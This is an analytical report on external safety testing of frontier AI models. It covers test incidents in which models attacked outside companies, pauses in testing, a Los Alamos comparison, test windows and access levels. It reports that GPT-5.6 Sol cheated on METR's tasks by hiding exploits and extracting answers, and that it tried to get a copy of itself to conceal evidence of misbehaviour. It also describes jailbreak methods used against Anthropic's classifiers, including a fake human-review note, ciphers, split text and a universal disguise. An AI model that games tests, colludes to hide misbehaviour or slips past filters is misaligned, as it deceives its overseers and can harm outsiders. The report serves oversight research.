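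Mythos 5 was harder to restrain. It stopped in 90 per cent of replays when a reminder of the scope was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when three turns of its own work followed the reminder. An instruction at the start of a run lasting thousands of actions may therefore have little effect by the time it matters. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) likewise warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It also advises testers to try out their emergency shutdown procedures, which could reveal faults like the broken abort command in January.

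These rules take time, and contractors have little of it. If the escape test and other checks took 24 hours of a 72-hour turnaround, only 48 hours would be left for testing. The checks could take longer still, because Anthropic advises partners to do extensive escape testing when they plan hundreds or thousands of runs. If a developer adds checks without extending the deadline, testers will have to test less or rush the checks. They could save time by reusing one thoroughly checked environment and quickly testing its connections each time, but they would still need to repeat the escape test for each more capable model.

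### When a test needs the internet

Irregular argues, much as AISI had, that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic. Anthropic's rules allow for this. Anthropic will work with the tester to decide whether together they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

The argument is sound in general, but it is a weak defence of the tests that went wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI believed those tests were offline and were prepared to use the results, so they can't have thought an internet connection was essential. The intended target was also inside a simulated network, as in AISI's test.

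The exception gives Anthropic a say in how outsiders test its models. That is reasonable after these incidents, but a developer could use it to keep a test weak. Having the developer give written reasons for each refusal, and letting the tester publish them, would guard against that.

In August, Irregular promised a white paper on safe cyber evaluations, including standards for internet access. By 3 November it had not announced a publication date. Meanwhile, it had said it was expanding its manual review of what models do and would set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans to document each test's set-up with its customers and to recheck fictional names before each run, since somebody can register a matching domain at any time. An address ending in ".test" would avoid that problem, because internet standards reserve the ending, but the model might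 infer from it that the target is fake.

OpenAI promised on 4 August to review its approach to outside testing "in the coming weeks". The review was to cover how OpenAI identifies risky tests, agrees on their scope, handles requests for internet access and decides when a run must stop. OpenAI did not commit to publishing the results, so outside testers may learn of any new rules only when they next negotiate a test. Separate rules from each developer would particularly burden a contractor like Irregular, which has run the same environment for at least four developers.

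### What the pause cost

External cyber tests of Anthropic's unreleased models stopped for at most 39 days, from 23 July to the announcement on 31 August. AISI's interruption was longer, at about nine weeks. Most of Anthropic's reinforcement learning had also resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk environments were still on hold pending a manual review or a better classifier. Irregular paused the affected evaluations too. Neither company has said how much money was lost or how many tests were delayed.

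Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. This move began in April, more than three months before Anthropic discovered the incidents, and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer. It should therefore not be counted as a disruption caused by the pause in testing, although Axios and ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* both present it as part of the response to the incidents.

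In April Anthropic had also frozen changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could win by cheating, and reinstated them only after repairs. Anthropic suspects that the faults it failed to remove contributed to the incidents, because training on such tasks can teach a model to pursue a goal recklessly.

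In its spring security drive, Anthropic reduced the number of accounts that could access model weights and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. It admits that it overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". While 150 extra engineers were securing Anthropic's network, its models were attacking outside companies from Irregular's network.

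## The 2004 shutdown of Los Alamos and what it cost

OpenAI and Anthropic have not said how much their 2026 pauses cost. US government auditors tried to estimate the cost of a much longer stoppage at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs and maintains nuclear weapons. On 7 July 2004, staff there reported two classified computer disks missing, and on 14 July a laser partially blinded a student who was not wearing eye protection. The laboratory's director, Pete Nanos, suspended nearly all work on 16 July. The stoppage officially ended on 27 May 2005, though most work had restarted long before then.

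The disks had never existed. Nanos told a US House of Representatives hearing in March 2005 that a custodian had issued two barcodes and entered them in the inventory, but nobody had attached them to disks. A stock check in April 2004 should have revealed the mistake, but the custodians did not do it properly and falsified the records.

By mid-August there were reports, citing an FBI investigation, that the disks had never existed, according to Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004). The riskiest work stayed shut down for months after that. Managers justified this by pointing to a wider decline in safety and to employees who had broken rules and then tried to hide it. The laboratory had recorded 98 reportable incidents in the year to June 2004, up from 81 in fiscal year 2002. This increase is weak evidence of a decline in safety, because if incidents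 happen independently, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large between two years about one time in five.

Holian, a scientist at the laboratory, objected in *Is There Really a Cowboy Culture of Arrogance at Los Alamos?* (2004) that Nanos had closed everything when the preliminary investigations had only just begun. The manager of the government's site office had already discussed a narrower option with the laboratory, a series of limited stoppages at individual facilities, but they had not agreed on a plan by July.

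### Restarting by level of risk

The fullest account of the stoppage is *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. The laboratory and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that oversees it, sorted the laboratory's work into 384 activities and gave each a risk level.

| Risk level | Activities | Examples | Needed before restart | Share approved to restart |
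|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 341 | Office work, unclassified computing | Training, a meeting between each employee and a supervisor, and a senior manager's approval | 75% by 31 July 2004; all by 18 August |
| 2 | 25 | Light laboratory work | Self-assessment, a review board, and approval by the director and the NNSA's site manager | 83% by 25 October; all by 16 December |
| 3 | 18 | Work with nuclear materials or classified disks | The same, plus an independent review of the facility | 21% by 25 October; 47% by 16 December; 78% by 3 February 2005 |

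Work with classified disks also needed the approval of the Deputy Secretary of Energy. Activities critical to the laboratory's mission or safety could continue under special NNSA oversight. One such exception let the laboratory ship nuclear fuel to France for a project that would otherwise have been delayed by several years and cost $1 billion more.

This system restarted 89 per cent of the activities within five weeks, but the other 11 per cent included much of the experimental work that the laboratory exists to do.

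### Why the estimates differ by $249 million

The laboratory estimated the cost of the shutdown at $121 million, and the NNSA estimated it at up to $370 million. These estimates are about 6 and 18 per cent of the laboratory's annual operating costs, which were about $2 billion.

| Cost, in millions of dollars | Laboratory | NNSA |
|---|---|---|
| Labour on research programmes | 74 | 196 |
| Support, such as administration | 23 | 154 |
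| Materials, subcontractors and other costs | 24 | 20 |
| Total | 121 | 370 |

The two estimates of lost research labour differ because the laboratory and the NNSA treated partly restarted departments differently. GAO gives the example of a department whose staff cost $10,000 a day and spend 40 per cent of their time on level 1 work, 50 per cent on level 2 and 10 per cent on level 3. The laboratory's method counts $6,000 a day as lost once level 1 work resumes, and $1,000 once level 2 resumes as well. The NNSA's method counts the full $10,000 until all three levels have resumed.

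If the three levels stay shut for 20, 60 and 120 working days respectively, the laboratory's method gives a cost of 20 × $4,000 + 60 × $5,000 + 120 × $1,000, or $500,000. The NNSA's method gives 120 × $10,000, or $1.2 million.

The gap in support costs has a similar cause. The laboratory stopped counting administrators once they were back at work, even if the research they supported was still shut down. GAO calculated that including these administrators would have raised the laboratory's figure to about $155 million.

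The NNSA knew its figure was too high and offered it only as an upper limit. The laboratory's figure was probably too low. It left out, for example, the time of the restart review board's 15 members, who spent four months or more on the work. It also relied on managers' estimates of how staff divided their time. Scientists who couldn't do experiments had written papers and cleared a backlog of low-risk jobs, which may have led managers to overestimate how much of the scientists' normal work was low-risk.

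GAO concluded that nobody could work out the true cost of the shutdown, because the laboratory had not recorded the hours staff spent on it. The laboratory's finance chief said that recording them would have required over 4,000 new accounting codes and distracted staff from restarting work. When the NNSA later asked for corrected timesheets going back to October, the laboratory replied that correcting them would take 16,000 hours and cost $1.6 million. GAO recommended that government laboratories have such codes ready for any future shutdown.

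### What the stoppage delayed

Programme managers told GAO that almost all programmes had caught up by the end of September 2005, and that the weapons programme had changed only one major delivery date. They had done this partly by dropping less important tests and leaving scientists less time to analyse the results of others. The managers were reassured that results so far had matched their models. But running fewer tests gives a programme fewer chances to find a result that doesn't match, so the stoppage may have led the laboratory to miss findings as well as lose time.

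The damage spread to other sites that depended on Los Alamos:

- Sandia National Laboratories could not build 300 planned neutron generators, a weapon component with a limited life, because Los Alamos had stopped supplying a part.
- A planned plant for dismantling the plutonium cores of surplus weapons lost $14 million, and the start of a demonstration of its equipment slipped by as much as 18 months.
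- The Air Force could not talk to Los Alamos engineers about a recalled part in sensors for its satellites, which contributed to a four-month delay.
- Some international nuclear inspectors went into the field untrained because Los Alamos had cancelled a course in identifying radioactive materials.

The stoppage also delayed safety work. The Pantex weapons plant in Texas was studying hazards to its own workers and needed Los Alamos to analyse them. Because the two sites exchanged this information on classified disks, one study finished about six months late and another about three. This part of the stoppage is a strong candidate for over-restriction, as defined for AI tests, because concern over two nonexistent disks delayed protection against real hazards.

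### What the laboratory gained

Staff identified more than 3,400 safety and security problems during the stoppage, and had to fix 430 of them before work could restart. Nanos told Congress that these findings vindicated the decision. However, the NNSA testified that reviews over the previous ten years had already found many of the problems, and that the laboratory had never fully carried out the resulting plans. The laboratory did not need to stop work to discover those problems, though a stoppage may have been the only way to get people to fix them.

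The clearest improvement was in the handling of classified disks. More than 4,500 employees once had direct access to them, in 733 rooms. Nanos moved the disks to central libraries in 37 rooms, under about 40 trained custodians. The laboratory also destroyed many disks. Nanos and the NNSA both measured the reduction from a peak of 80,000, but according to GAO, the total had already fallen to about 35,000 before the stoppage, which reduced it to 20,000.

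The evidence on safety is less encouraging. In March 2005, workers repairing a waste tank breathed in plutonium after taking off their respirators in contaminated air. Jerry Paul, the NNSA's deputy head, testified that the required repairs would have prevented the accident (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *A Review of Ongoing Management Concerns at Los Alamos National Laboratory*, 2005). About three of the roughly 400 restart conditions concerned that facility, and people had signed them off as met when they were not. An NNSA review found eight such conditions in all, only 2 per cent of the total.

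Bart Stupak, a member of the committee, said his staff had learned that the radiation technician in that accident had received no retraining during the stoppage, because radiation protection counted as essential work and had never stopped. The NNSA maintained that essential work had to go through the restart process too. If Stupak was right, a weak part of the safety system went unreviewed because it was exempt from the stoppage.

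The shutdown did not end security failures either. In 2006 a contract employee unlawfully removed classified information, according to GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008). That incident is evidence against any claim that ten months of disruption had solved the problem, though it doesn't prove that the reforms failed.

### How heavy rules can reduce security

Many staff had resented the laboratory's rules for years. A 2001 report to its managers found that employees saw excessive safety and security requirements as an obstacle to their science. In July 2004 some employees had a bumper sticker reading "Striving for a Work-free Safe Zone", according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Nuclear Lab’s ‘Cowboy Culture’* (2004). Officials told GAO that this attitude had caused the problems, not a lack of rules or training.

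In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) offer another way to understand such resentment. They interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. The main influences included the burden a rule placed on employees, the benefit they got from following it, and the burdens and benefits they expected in future. The researchers concluded that people comply up to a threshold, beyond which compliance falls. They compare this limited willingness to a budget, which managers should spend on the rules that matter most.

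According to a slide presentation on the study, *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, the effort adds up across unrelated tasks, such as remembering passwords and encrypting files, and the effort a rule seems to take matters more than the measured effort. The presentation's examples of insecure behaviour include staff who copied and emailed restricted documents, and a railway company whose brochure showed passwords on a whiteboard.

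An extra rule can therefore make an organisation less secure. Suppose an evaluator will tolerate about an hour of security work a day, and already spends 20 minutes checking that the sandbox is isolated, 20 reading logs and 15 logging in through a secure system. A new 20-minute approval form brings the total to 75. The test won't start without the form, but nobody would notice a missed isolation check, so the evaluator drops the check, even though it is the more useful protection. The organisation's records may still show that someone did the check.

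The false stock check at Los Alamos may have been a workaround of this kind. Nanos testified that many custodians did the job part-time, with low status, little authority and no specific training. But the two who falsified the records may have had other reasons.

Later research supports the idea in part. University College London's submission to REF 2021, the UK's national assessment of university research, describes interviews with about 100 employees at each of two large organisations. Where official procedures were unworkable, staff developed their own, which the researchers call "shadow security". They were still trying to protect the organisation, but in ways its security managers had not approved and might not know about.

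Effort is only part of the explanation. Sasse and co-authors analysed 93 interviews at two multinational companies and found that behaviour depended on how well people understood the risks and how they felt about the policy. Staff at one company behaved more securely because they understood the risks better and viewed the policy more favourably. This gives some support to the officials who blamed attitudes at Los Alamos, although burdensome rules may be one cause of a bad attitude.

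All this research relies on interviews with employees, and Sasse took part in much of it. Interviews are good for finding workarounds, but they cannot show how many breaches lighter rules would have prevented.

### What carries over to AI evaluation

The case for stopping first and investigating later is stronger in AI evaluation than it was at Los Alamos. Halting a chemistry experiment there did nothing to recover a missing disk, but an agent attacking an outside company can do more damage every hour it runs, and stopping one run loses little work. This justifies immediately halting the run and others that share its network or tools, but not a long halt to tests that have no route to outsiders.

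The same risk levels would work well for AI tests. Tests that use computer-graded questions and give the model no tools could restart within days. Tests in an offline cyber range could follow once someone had checked that the range was isolated, and tests with internet access and reduced safeguards would come last. An urgent test of a model's dangerous abilities might qualify for an exception, but judging by the plutonium accident, exempted work probably needs at least as much checking as the rest.

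The compliance budget describes people, and there is no evidence that AI agents tire of rules as people do. Testers can therefore place many technical limits on an agent without using up anyone's patience, provided the limits work automatically. But the staff who run the tests have limited patience, and their workarounds are more dangerous than an office worker's because a capable agent may be searching the same systems for a way out. An agent could find and use a password left in a test environment within hours, while one on an office whiteboard may go unnoticed for months.

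Evaluators' tolerance for effort should influence how an organisation protects outsiders, but not how much protection they get, because outsiders bear the harm and have no say in the rules. *Human aspects of cyber security* (2018) recommends making the secure choice the default, so that acting insecurely takes more effort. For AI tests, that could mean a ready-made sandbox that starts with no internet connection and keeps its own logs. A few specialists could maintain it for everyone, much as 40 custodians took over the disks at Los Alamos.

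An AI developer could also learn from the laboratory's accounts. Before its next pause, it could create an accounting code for staff time lost to stoppages and a list of the evaluations each stoppage cancels or delays. The list should include any model release the company approved without a planned test, since neither of the Los Alamos estimates would have captured such a loss.

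## How much time and access outside evaluators get before release

Outside testing can be inadequate even when no incident interrupts it. The developer decides when evaluators first get access to a new model and when to release it, which is often about a week later.

### Testing by agreement

The main government testers are AISI in the UK and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US. Both test unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers. AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. Independent groups such as METR tend to specialise. SecureBio tests for biological risks, and Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend.

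Developers ran 68 per cent of the 519 evaluations that *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps from 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and its tests. The same few outside groups appear repeatedly, and some receive money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline. It says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that payment never depends on the results.

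OpenAI sometimes asks outsiders to review its tests rather than run their own. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user could achieve. Few outside groups have the computing power to repeat that work, so OpenAI had outsiders review its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the procedure in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Such a review can catch a bad method, but the reviewers still depend on the developer's data.

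Assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI has published excerpts. One requires assessors to get written approval before publishing research. It also treats the outputs of any non-public model as confidential, including versions and snapshots still unreleased when the assessor wants to publish. Developers normally never release a version with reduced safeguards, so the clause, read literally, could keep results from that version secret even after the main model is public. Those results are often the best evidence of what the model can do. Another excerpt ends most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and it has approved reports by METR, Apollo and Irregular.

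### Test windows

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* has the fullest public list of testing periods. Its author, miclchen, compiled the list with an AI model and spot-checked the entries. The list omits tests of undisclosed length, so it cannot show how long tests typically last. The table gives a selection of its entries.

| Model | Release | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
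| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI, Apollo | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

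The outside testing of GPT-5 came closest to the 20 working days in the EU's Code of Practice. METR received its first checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) four weeks before release and gave OpenAI preliminary results about three weeks later. AISI had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6, less than even AISI's lightest tier of testing normally takes.

Apollo received one checkpoint of the same model on 24 January and another on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it declined to give any formal assessment. Declining was more useful to readers than a rushed test that found nothing, which they could have mistaken for a pass.

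Besides time, AISI has asked for regular technical discussions with the developer's staff and the results of internal evaluations, which help AISI calibrate its own. These requests appear in *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a repost of the institute's own article. AISI also wants to check the quality of its results and report them before release. If testing ends just before launch, the developer has little chance to act on a bad result.

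The time evaluators get before release has not obviously grown since 2024, but the tests now take longer. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that many earlier evaluations treated a model like a chatbot. An agent may work on one task for more than a day, as some did in Irregular's tests. If a 30-hour run fails because of a bug, a tester with three days can repeat it only once.

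The drawback of starting earlier is that the developer may still be training the model. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5. As a compromise, evaluators could do the slow work of building and debugging tests on an early checkpoint, then repeat the most informative tests on the final version.

### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the Hugging Face break-in a month later. OpenAI gave METR unusually good access: the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, a setup guide for OpenAI's agent software, and answers to a risk questionnaire.

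METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of software task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating, which it defines as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

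| How METR counts a cheating run | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose ten tasks would each take a person 20 hours, and the model solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. It scores 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 57 per cent (four out of seven) if METR discards those runs. The first score puts the model's time horizon below 20 hours, while the other two put it above.

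None of the methods is clearly right. Counting a run in which the model takes a shortcut as a failure can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the task properly. Counting a refusal as a failure can understate ability in much the same way. Counting the shortcut run as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding such runs left METR with no data on several of its long tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model.

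METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but based this on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. METR needed tasks the model could not cheat on, or enough time to repair the ones the model had exploited and run them again. More access to the model would probably not have helped much.

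The access revealed a good deal about the model's behaviour. METR saw it reasoning about the test environment, and OpenAI reported incidents from its own use, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found this partly reassuring, since a company that catches and reports such incidents would probably catch worse ones. The July break-in weakens that argument, because OpenAI had found the earlier incidents by monitoring its internal deployments and did not monitor the July evaluations in the same way. METR acknowledged that an ordinary pre-release test cannot establish whether models are merely getting better at evading a developer's monitors, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

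OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text. METR says both sides informally understood that the review was only for confidential information, and that METR changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". A contract that let the developer remove only specified kinds of confidential information would let METR enforce that understanding.

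### What the US and UK institutes found in Anthropic's safeguards

CAISI and AISI got clearer results from a different kind of test, in which they attacked successive versions of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers over about a year. These classifiers are the filters Anthropic uses to detect and block jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what the testers received and what they found.

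Anthropic supplied versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so testers could get an attack working on an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. They also saw the classifier's scores, so even when the filter blocked an attempt, they could see whether a change to the prompt had brought the attack closer to success. Documents on the safeguards' design and known weaknesses helped them decide where to look.

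The outside evaluators found that a false note claiming a human had reviewed the material could get it past the filter. Other attacks used ciphers or split harmful text into harmless-looking pieces. The most consequential attack was a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for many harmful requests. It disguised the exchange so the classifier did not recognise it. Anthropic decided a patch would not be enough and restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness.

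The post does not say how many weaknesses the testers would have found without the extra access, so the claim that it helped rests on Anthropic's own judgement. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* supports that judgement, crediting both Anthropic and OpenAI with providing non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Anthropic and the Institute both want their partnership to continue, so neither is a neutral source. But Anthropic rebuilt part of its defences in response to a finding, so that finding was probably not trivial.

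The institutes' task was easier than METR's in one respect. A single working jailbreak proves that a weakness exists, however many other attempts fail, while the accuracy of a time horizon depends on results across a whole set of tasks. The institutes also had many more chances, because they could attack a new version after each repair and were in touch with Anthropic every day at critical times. They could not have worked this way with only a week before release, whatever documents they had.

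### The September 2026 dispute

A voluntary agreement can also fail because a government intervenes. In early September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners got the models. The official also said it was "because they're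 American companies" and called the arrangement existing policy. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

The security argument has some force for a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released only to a set of US organisations. If the model could find flaws in government computers, officials would want to fix them before more people could use it. The argument is much weaker for a model that is about to go on general sale, because keeping it from AISI protects very little once customers have it. This applied to Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic launched on 22 September, and to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI launched the same day (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

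AISI can test a public model after its release, but this is a poor substitute for testing before release. Charnock and colleagues point out that a released product's safeguards can hide its full ability, and that usage limits may leave evaluators with too few runs for a statistically reliable result. By then, customers also have access to any dangerous ability the evaluators find.

Running government tests one after another also takes time that the schedule may not allow. CAISI had a one-week window for Claude Opus 4.6, and AISI had three working days. If AISI had needed to wait for CAISI to finish, Anthropic would have had to start earlier, delay the release or drop the British test. The US could have kept its priority with less disruption by testing at the same time as AISI and receiving the results first.

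The White House had not published the voluntary framework for testing frontier models that it finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Nobody outside the process could therefore check what the framework required.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its request. Developers could again give AISI early access without conflict with the administration, according to a Reuters account in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) credits lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and says the decision also covers Google DeepMind. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment to Reuters.

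The interruption lasted about a month. Its effect on cyber testing is hard to isolate because AISI had paused its own highest-risk cyber evaluations until 1 October after the July incident. The reversal restored permission to share models but did not create a right to test them, so another official could make the same request.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues want developers and evaluators to describe access in the same terms. They propose three levels, each based on how deeply evaluators can access the model and how much information they get about it.

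| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

They expect deeper access to reduce false alarms as well as missed dangers, because evaluators with more context are less likely to overstate a risk. They think most of the security problems have solutions that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts that close automatically and rooms where auditors can read documents but not remove them. Some newer tools are less practical. For example, secure enclaves let someone run computations on a model without seeing its weights, but they still require all parties to be online at once.

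The suggested uses are circular because somebody has to decide how large the jump in ability is before choosing the level of access. That person will usually work for the developer, so a model with a jump the developer missed would get the lightest test. An agreement could reduce this risk by giving evaluators the right to move up a level of access if their first results are surprising.

Some real arrangements also fit the levels poorly. Charnock and colleagues allow a black-box tester to see a model's chain of thought, but Hurel and colleagues, who adopt the same three levels, put the raw chain of thought in AL2. METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore fall under either level. CAISI and AISI had detailed internal documents on Anthropic's safeguards, but Anthropic's post mentions no access to model weights. Agreements would be clearer if they stated model access, information and time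 separately, as Charnock and colleagues do in the more detailed taxonomy behind their levels.

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". This includes access to internal parts of the model and to versions without safeguards, but only where appropriate. Under the code, "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but the code does not specify when each standard applies. Charnock and colleagues interpret these standards as corresponding to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively.

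The code is more concrete about time. It considers a minimum of 20 working days suitable for "most" risks and ways of testing, so a developer can argue that a particular test needs less, and a short window does not by itself prove a breach. A developer could show good faith by publishing the dates on which each evaluator's access began and ended, and its reasons for any window shorter than 20 working days.

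### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

Hurel and colleagues tried to identify the security risks each kind of access creates. Their report for RUSI draws on 39 experts, including staff of AI developers, evaluators and security specialists, mostly through three online workshops between October and December 2025. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026. Google, which develops models that outsiders evaluate, supported the project, but Hurel and colleagues say the report's views are not necessarily Google's.

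The matrix sets types of access against types of risk. The access types include querying the model, reading its internals, changing its internals, seeing its settings or training data, and using the tools and computers around it. The report gives the number of types as six in some places and seven in others, while the matrix has eight rows because it lists training data and evaluation results separately. Four of the risks are stealing a model, tampering with it, getting around its safeguards, and learning enough to build a similar one. The others are accidental exposure, stolen credentials, accounts that stay open after a test, and "weaponisation", the use of a model's abilities to cause real harm.

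A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that type of access. Medium means the access helps substantially, and low means it helps only a little or indirectly. The ratings are expert judgements, which the authors call indicative, not measured rates of harm.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a small amount of fine-tuning would bring back dangerous biological knowledge that safety training had hidden. The evaluator fine-tunes a copy of the model on a few hundred examples and compares its score with the original's. This counts as write access to the model's internals, which is the riskiest type of access according to the paper.

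| Risk from write access | Rating | Examples of suggested controls |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with the model | High | None listed under this heading |
| Getting around safeguards | High | Fine-tuning inside a sandbox; a time limit on access |
| Weaponisation | High | Vetting; a deadline for telling the developer about dangerous abilities |
| Accounts left open | High | Credentials that expire automatically |
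| Model theft | Medium | A workspace that blocks exports; session logs |
| Accidental exposure | Medium | Tools that detect data leaving; staff training |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | Hardware security keys; monitoring for unusual activity |

The gap in the first row matters less than it seems. If the developer gives the evaluator a separate copy of the model and deletes it afterwards, tampering with that copy cannot affect the product. Sandboxed fine-tuning, which the report lists under a different risk, would give much the same protection.

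Most of these controls would barely affect the test, but two could interfere with it. If exports are blocked, the evaluator has to score the answers on the developer's computers, where the developer might see the test questions and train later models to do well on them. An automatic expiry date can end the work too soon. If a training run fails on the second-to-last day, the evaluator has no time to repeat it, so the agreement should allow a short extension for technical failures.

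The matrix has no column for what a developer would fail to learn by refusing access. A developer can use it to justify a refusal as easily as to choose a safeguard, even though it is meant to support wider testing. For the fine-tuning example, the missing entry would be something like "cannot tell whether a thief or a dishonest user could restore the model's knowledge of pathogens". A manager could then at least compare that with the seven risks.

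RUSI's matrix, published in May 2026, also concentrates on accidents and people who misuse access rather than on models that misbehave. For the tools and network connections around a model, it marks both weaponisation and accidental exposure as not applicable. Within three months of its publication, models being tested at OpenAI, AISI and Irregular's customers had attacked outsiders through such connections. A developer would therefore need to use the matrix alongside rules for the test environment, like those Anthropic wrote after its own incidents.

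Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, doubts that developers' own security would prevent a hostile state from stealing their models. If Irving is right, strict controls on evaluators would close only one of several routes to theft. Those controls would still be worth having where they interfere little with the test, but the risk of theft would be a weak reason to refuse a test altogether.

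### Whether companies act on the findings

More access is of limited value if developers ignore what evaluators find. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, is the largest attempt to check whether they do. Stephen Casper, one of its four authors, also co-wrote the papers by Charnock and colleagues and by Casper and colleagues that argue for deeper access.

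Researchers collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 211 as adverse results about a particular model or developer that might point to a credible safety hazard. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86 per cent), they found no specific and proportionate response publicly documented by the company.

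The 86 per cent is the share of findings to which no company publicly linked a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model. It would include a problem that a developer fixed without announcing it after an evaluator's private report. The study also covers only published findings, and confidentiality agreements may have kept others unpublished. The figure is therefore better evidence that outsiders cannot tell what happened to most findings than that companies ignored them.

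There was little sign that governments responded either. The paper found some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action. It recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and following up, like those that regulators use for food, drugs and transport. European banks already have to give their supervisor a repair plan that names who will fix each weakness. A developer could adopt a simpler version by agreeing, before a test begins, to answer each serious finding in writing and let the evaluator publish the answer.

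## Outside assessors working inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Evaluators who test a model before release, even at length, see little of what its developer does with it while building it. Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access to its internal records and staff. METR sent one to Anthropic in March 2026 and joined Redwood Research in investigating the July break-in from inside OpenAI. In the autumn, both companies agreed to broader arrangements. Other industries have long used similar arrangements. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every power plant, and federal examiners work continuously in the largest banks (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026).

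### Why test from the inside

*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Its case for embedded evaluators rests on three premises, and the evidence for them is uneven.

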